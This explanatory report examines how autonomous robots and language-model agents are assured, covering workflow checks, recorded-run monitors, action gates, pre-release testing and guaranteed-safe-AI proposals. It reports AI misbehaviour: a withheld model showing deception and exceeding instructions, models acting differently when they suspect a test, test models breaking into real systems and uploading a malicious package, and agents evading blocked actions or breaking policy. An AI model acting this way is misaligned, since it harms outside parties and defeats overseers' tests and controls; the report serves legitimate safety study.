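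The feature had not changed, so repeating only the tests for the prediction software might not have revealed the problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording what each component relies on, as in the assume/guarantee specifications described earlier. If the new prediction software satisfies the same written guarantee as the old one, the remaining proofs still hold. This works only if someone has written down the relevant guarantee, in this case that the software does not mistake a bus picking up children for one waiting to move. Repeating a broad set of tests on the complete system protects against violations of guarantees that nobody wrote down.

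The first known incident occurred on 22 September, about a week after most cars received the release. Waymo validated a correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had resulted.

According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. Cars had continued to pass stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the correction. The violations may have had other causes, so they do not prove that the correction failed. But they do show that a regulator should require separate evidence that a fault has been fixed, including evidence from operation.

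### A decision for the inspection robot

Suppose the owner of a nuclear store must decide whether Abeywickrama and colleagues' inspection robot can start its patrols. The table divides the owner's claims into those that evidence can settle before deployment and those that must stay open. All the evidence in the table is hypothetical.

| Claim | Evidence before release | Status at release |
|---|---|---|
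| After a warning-level reading, the controller commands a slow speed before the next move | Exhaustive check of the installed code, allowing every sequence of readings | Closed until the code changes |
| The robot can stop before it reaches a fixed obstacle | Proof of the braking rule, with braking and distance measurements on the store's floors | Closed for those floors; a monitor checks the braking rate |
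| Fewer than 5% of patrols enter a no-go zone | 59 patrols in a full-size mock-up without an entry | Closed at 95% confidence, if the mock-up is realistic |
| Fewer than 0.1% of patrols enter a no-go zone | Would take about 3,000 patrols without an entry | Open |
| The radiation sensor stays accurate after months of exposure | Calibration and a short radiation test | Open; staff compare it regularly with a second sensor |
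| Critical radiation is as rare as the model assumes | Past surveys of the store | Open; staff count how often the robot halts |
| The patrols give staff the information they need | Interviews and a demonstration | Open; staff review the first month's results |

At one patrol a day, collecting 3,000 patrols would take more than eight years. The owner can avoid waiting by making a failure less serious. If nobody may enter the hall during a patrol, a robot that strays into a no-go zone may be damaged or contaminated, but it will not hit a worker. A 5% limit might then be tolerable, but it probably would not be if people had to work beside the robot, so the owner should refuse that use for now.

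The owner should also decide in advance which results would stop the patrols. If the model's radiation figures are right and the robot always halts at once after a critical reading, about 6% of patrols should end in a halt. The chance of four or more halts in the first 20 patrols would then be only about 3%. Each halt may also require someone to enter a radioactive area to retrieve the robot. If a fourth halt occurs within those 20 patrols, the owner should suspend the patrols and have staff measure the radiation again.

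On this evidence, the owner could approve patrols in one empty hall, with a technician following each of the first 20 from outside. A second hall would require new braking measurements if it had a different floor, and new mock-up patrols if it had a different layout. After an update to the controller's code, engineers would have to repeat the exhaustive check before relying on the first claim again. If the update also changed how the robot navigates, they would have to repeat the 59 patrols.

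## Can AI agents built on language models be assured in the same way?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and feeding the results back so it can choose its next step. People use such agents to write software, answer customers and handle correspondence. Some methods developed for cars and aircraft also apply to agents, but mostly to the software around the model.

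### How agents differ from vehicles and robots

The nuclear inspection robot has one task that its designers specified in advance, whereas an agent's task is whatever its user types. Users write in ordinary language, so there are far too many possible inputs to test. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms. Engineers can set numerical limits for an encounter between two aircraft, but nobody can use such limits to separate harmful requests from the rest.

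Even with such limits, the model would be too large to verify. Most language models are transformers. The best verifier of 2026 left many checks undecided even on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and leading language models are far larger.

An agent also has no fixed operational design domain. A company can create one, for example by giving the agent only a dozen tools and limiting it to questions about phone contracts. But customers can still write anything, and an agent that browses the web reads pages nobody has vetted.

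Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) also note in *Beyond Component Testing* that repeating a test can produce a different series of actions, so passing it once means little. Failures often come from interactions among the model, its memory, its tools and its users, so the whole agent can fail even when every part passes its own tests. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 105 focus mainly on how agents behave and only 14 on whether evidence stays valid over time.

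### Checking the workflow and permissions

The software around the model is ordinary software, so engineers can check it without analysing the network. If an agent's email account can save drafts but not send them, the agent cannot send email from that account, whatever the model writes. Engineers can confirm this by checking the account's permissions.

They can also check the agent's workflow. Many developers lay out an agent's steps as a graph, in which each node is a step, such as a call to the model, a call to a tool or an approval by a person, and arrows show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from four common programming frameworks and searches it exhaustively, much as a model checker would. No one has to translate the agent by hand, a task that took NASA's engineers about 12 person-weeks for the Remote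 Agent.

In one Agentproof example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. A developer forgets to connect the normal draft to the sending step, so replies to normal emails are drafted but never sent, and no warning appears. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

Suppose the developer adds the missing arrow, and the company then requires a person to review every reply before the agent sends it. By mistake, the developer puts the review step only on the urgent branch. Agentproof can check the rule as follows:

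1. It removes every human step from the graph, along with the arrows into and out of it.
2. It starts at the entry and follows the remaining arrows to find every step it can still reach.
3. It reaches the sending step through the normal branch, so some replies can go out without review. It reports the path: start, classify, router, normal handler, draft, send.
4. The developer changes the graph so that both drafts lead to the review, and only the review leads to sending. When Agentproof repeats the search without the human step, it stops at the drafts, so the rule holds.

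The result covers every path, whichever branch the model chooses. The tool ignores the conditions for choosing a branch, so it may also report paths that the agent would never take.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five contained a structural defect, such as a dead end, and the tool found all five. Ten had no human approval step, but the reported precision implies that only three were clear violations. One was a false alarm, and the other six were debatable because low-risk tasks may not need approval. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects, so the results show what the tool can detect but don't measure how common the defects are. The structural checks are also fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

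The tool's reliability depends on how it reads the graph. In one framework, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It would miss a review step called "manager approval", and it might mistake a model-run step called "humanise text" for a human one.

One of its rule formats also misses some violations. The rule "draft email → F human review" should mean that a review eventually follows every draft. As published, the check flags a violation only if the agent writes a second draft before a review, so an agent that drafts one email and sends it unreviewed would pass. The path search in the example does not have this problem. Neither check covers what the emails contain or whether the reviewer reads them.

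### Evidence from recorded runs

Engineers can learn more about an agent's decisions by recording its runs and checking them afterwards. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, October 2026) examines how to combine several such checks. It uses 456 published runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks and a second language model playing the customer. The agent used a Claude model from February 2025, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the way the paper combines evidence applies more widely.

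Huang added the checks one at a time and counted the runs that at least one of them had flagged.

| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | The wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of 19 rules drawn from the company's policy and procedures | 391 |
| Support checker | Certain decisions that the agent's own findings did not justify | 401 |
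| Warning monitor | Resemblance to runs that the benchmark failed | 407 |

Each check found something the earlier ones had missed. In one run, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, which the policy forbids. The benchmark scored the run as a success because it required only that the agent transfer the customer to a person. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30.

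In another run, the agent read twice that the customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer so, and then sold the customer more data for $2. It had checked usage before the sale, as the policy required. The benchmark failed the run because of its outcome, but only the support checker identified the unjustified sale.

The checks flagged nothing in the remaining 49 runs, but the agent broke a written formatting rule in at least 45 of them. The rule forbids combining a tool call with ordinary text in one message, and Huang left it out of the count. The agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs, so at most four of the unflagged runs can have obeyed it. The rule is minor, but a serious failure could also go unflagged if no check covered it. For example, someone could mislead an agent with a selection of true facts, and all four checks could miss the deception because each fact would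 be correct and the agent might break no rule.

Six of the 407 runs may be false alarms, because they passed the benchmark and only the warning monitor flagged them. The monitor and the benchmark identified 161 of the same failures, far more than the 93 expected by chance, but this overlap is not independent confirmation because Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's scores. Because of that training, the monitor also missed all 30 violations of the contract rule, which the benchmark does not detect.

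Even a perfect record on one rule supports only a modest claim. The agent never made more than one tool call per message. Four attempts at the same task are not independent, so Huang counts 114 tasks instead of 456 runs. At 95% confidence, the violation rate is then below:

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

This bound applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A gate, a small program that checks each tool call before it takes effect, can guarantee that an agent follows some rules. Huang tried a gate that refuses to restore a line once the agent's records show that the line's contract has ended. The gate refused all 30 forbidden restorations when replayed on the recorded runs. The guarantee holds whatever the model does, as long as every call passes through the gate and the gate keeps the relevant records.

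Adding a gate changes the system, so recordings of the agent without one don't show what it would do after the gate blocked an action. A gate also cannot make an agent do something it has omitted, such as running a diagnostic test after a repair.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), shows why it matters what an agent does after an action is blocked. In one study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a good reason to test the agent again with its gates in place, although it is a single result and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

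### What developers test before release

The companies that build the largest models also test the models themselves, because other people will use them in agents and settings the companies cannot foresee. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5.5 model summarises a typical set of tests. They measure both what the model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and how it tends to behave, including whether it refuses harmful requests or follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. In one set of agent tests without the company's usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security work most often of the models tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

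OpenAI found in alignment tests that its GPT-6 Astra model was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The comparison shows which model behaves better in the tests, but not whether either is safe enough.

Outside organisations do some of the testing. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed how far Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to the model and some information but did not pay it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR's observations date from 23 September and concern an early version of the model. They apply to the version Anthropic released on 9 November only if later changes did not affect the abilities METR tested.

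Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines such evidence in an argument much like a safety case. One of its claims is that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The evidence for this claim includes tests of the model and experience with earlier models. That experience deserves caution because Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's past successes add only a little confidence in its next system. The report also expresses likelihood in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which cannot be compared directly with a failure rate.

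### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was to carry out more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

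OpenAI had raised its alignment thresholds earlier in the year, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks. Raising a threshold before a model's results arrive makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the model.

The decision is good evidence that pre-release tests can expose serious faults and that a company will sometimes act on them at commercial cost. It does not show how many faults of this kind the tests miss. Developers could estimate that by training models with known faults and counting how many the testers find.

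### Models that suspect a test

Pre-release tests are informative only if the model behaves much the same way in use. A car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road, but a language model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Anthropic looked for evidence that treating a situation as a test influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices. An investigator reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the results, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

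The 43% figure does not show how much better or worse the model would behave in use, which is cheema's main criticism and a sound one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and suspecting a test always prevents misbehaviour. If it suspects a test in 43% of cases, it misbehaves in 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%, of the other cases. If it suspected a test in 96% of cases, that rate would be 1%/0.04, or 25%. But if suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 1% however often the model suspects a test.

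Testers could measure the effect by running the same scenario with and without the clues that suggest a test. This would work only if they knew what the clues were. They could also compare the agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in monitored use on real tasks.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Believing that nothing was real may have made Claude models less careful in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

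Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents.

The testers also made a mistake in assuming that the environment was isolated. They could have checked before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. A second, independent block on network access would also have kept one wrong setting from exposing outside systems.

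The incidents also weaken the case for relying on tests in which a model is told that nothing is real. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation may do the same in operation if it mistakes the real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 cites the incidents as the reason for raising the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had not designed its planned tests to produce such events.

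### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace much of this testing with proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
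- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The earlier proof about a robot approaching a wall is a small example. The equations of motion are the world model, "never hit the wall" is the specification, and the algebra serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for far more capable systems, and argue that the main alternatives, including testing, are inadequate for such systems. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. AI could help write the models and proofs, while people examine the models and a simple program checks the proofs.

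Critics doubt that anyone can model enough of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious threats involve systems such as the human body, which are too complex to model accurately and whose starting conditions nobody can measure precisely enough. An office agent raises a similar problem because the effect of its emails depends on how people respond.

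Supporters reply that a world model does not have to be exact if it allows for the worst case. Engineers who don't know how slippery a floor is can prove that a robot stops even on the slipperiest floor they consider possible. They can also require safety under several competing models. This is a good answer where people can agree on a worst case, but the resulting system refuses many useful actions. For example, if the worst case for an email is that the recipient reacts violently, the agent would never send one.

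Uncertainty about the world model also limits what a proof can establish:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million if the model is correct, but assessors are only 99% confident that it is. The overall probability of harm could still be just over 1%, and a better proof would hardly change that.

Specifying harm is the other main difficulty. An email agent could cause harm by leaking a secret, insulting a customer or giving bad medical advice, and no formula covers all the possibilities. Defenders of the approach answer that a specification can rule out a few definite outcomes, such as sending customer records outside the company, without capturing everything people value. Narrowing the specification this way makes the proof more feasible, but other evidence then has to cover the remaining harms.

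AI might help write specifications too, but Dantas and colleagues call this step the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated planning problems from English into a formal language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but people would still have to check the meaning of each formula, as the experts did for the dressing robot.

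### What had been delivered by 2026

Progress has been clearest on the verifier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a computer can check every step. Long proofs are therefore quickly becoming easier to produce. But mathematicians already agreed on exactly what the theorem states, whereas nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for an office agent to be safe.

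Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency created a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. In May 2026, Dantas and colleagues searched for studies of agents based on language models and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature method. It reduced unsafe actions by about 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

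The results closest to the full proposal are for much narrower systems, such as the neural networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. For these networks, the equations of flight are the world model, and the minimum distance between aircraft is the specification. Researchers could prove some of these networks safe because a few numbers describe each encounter.
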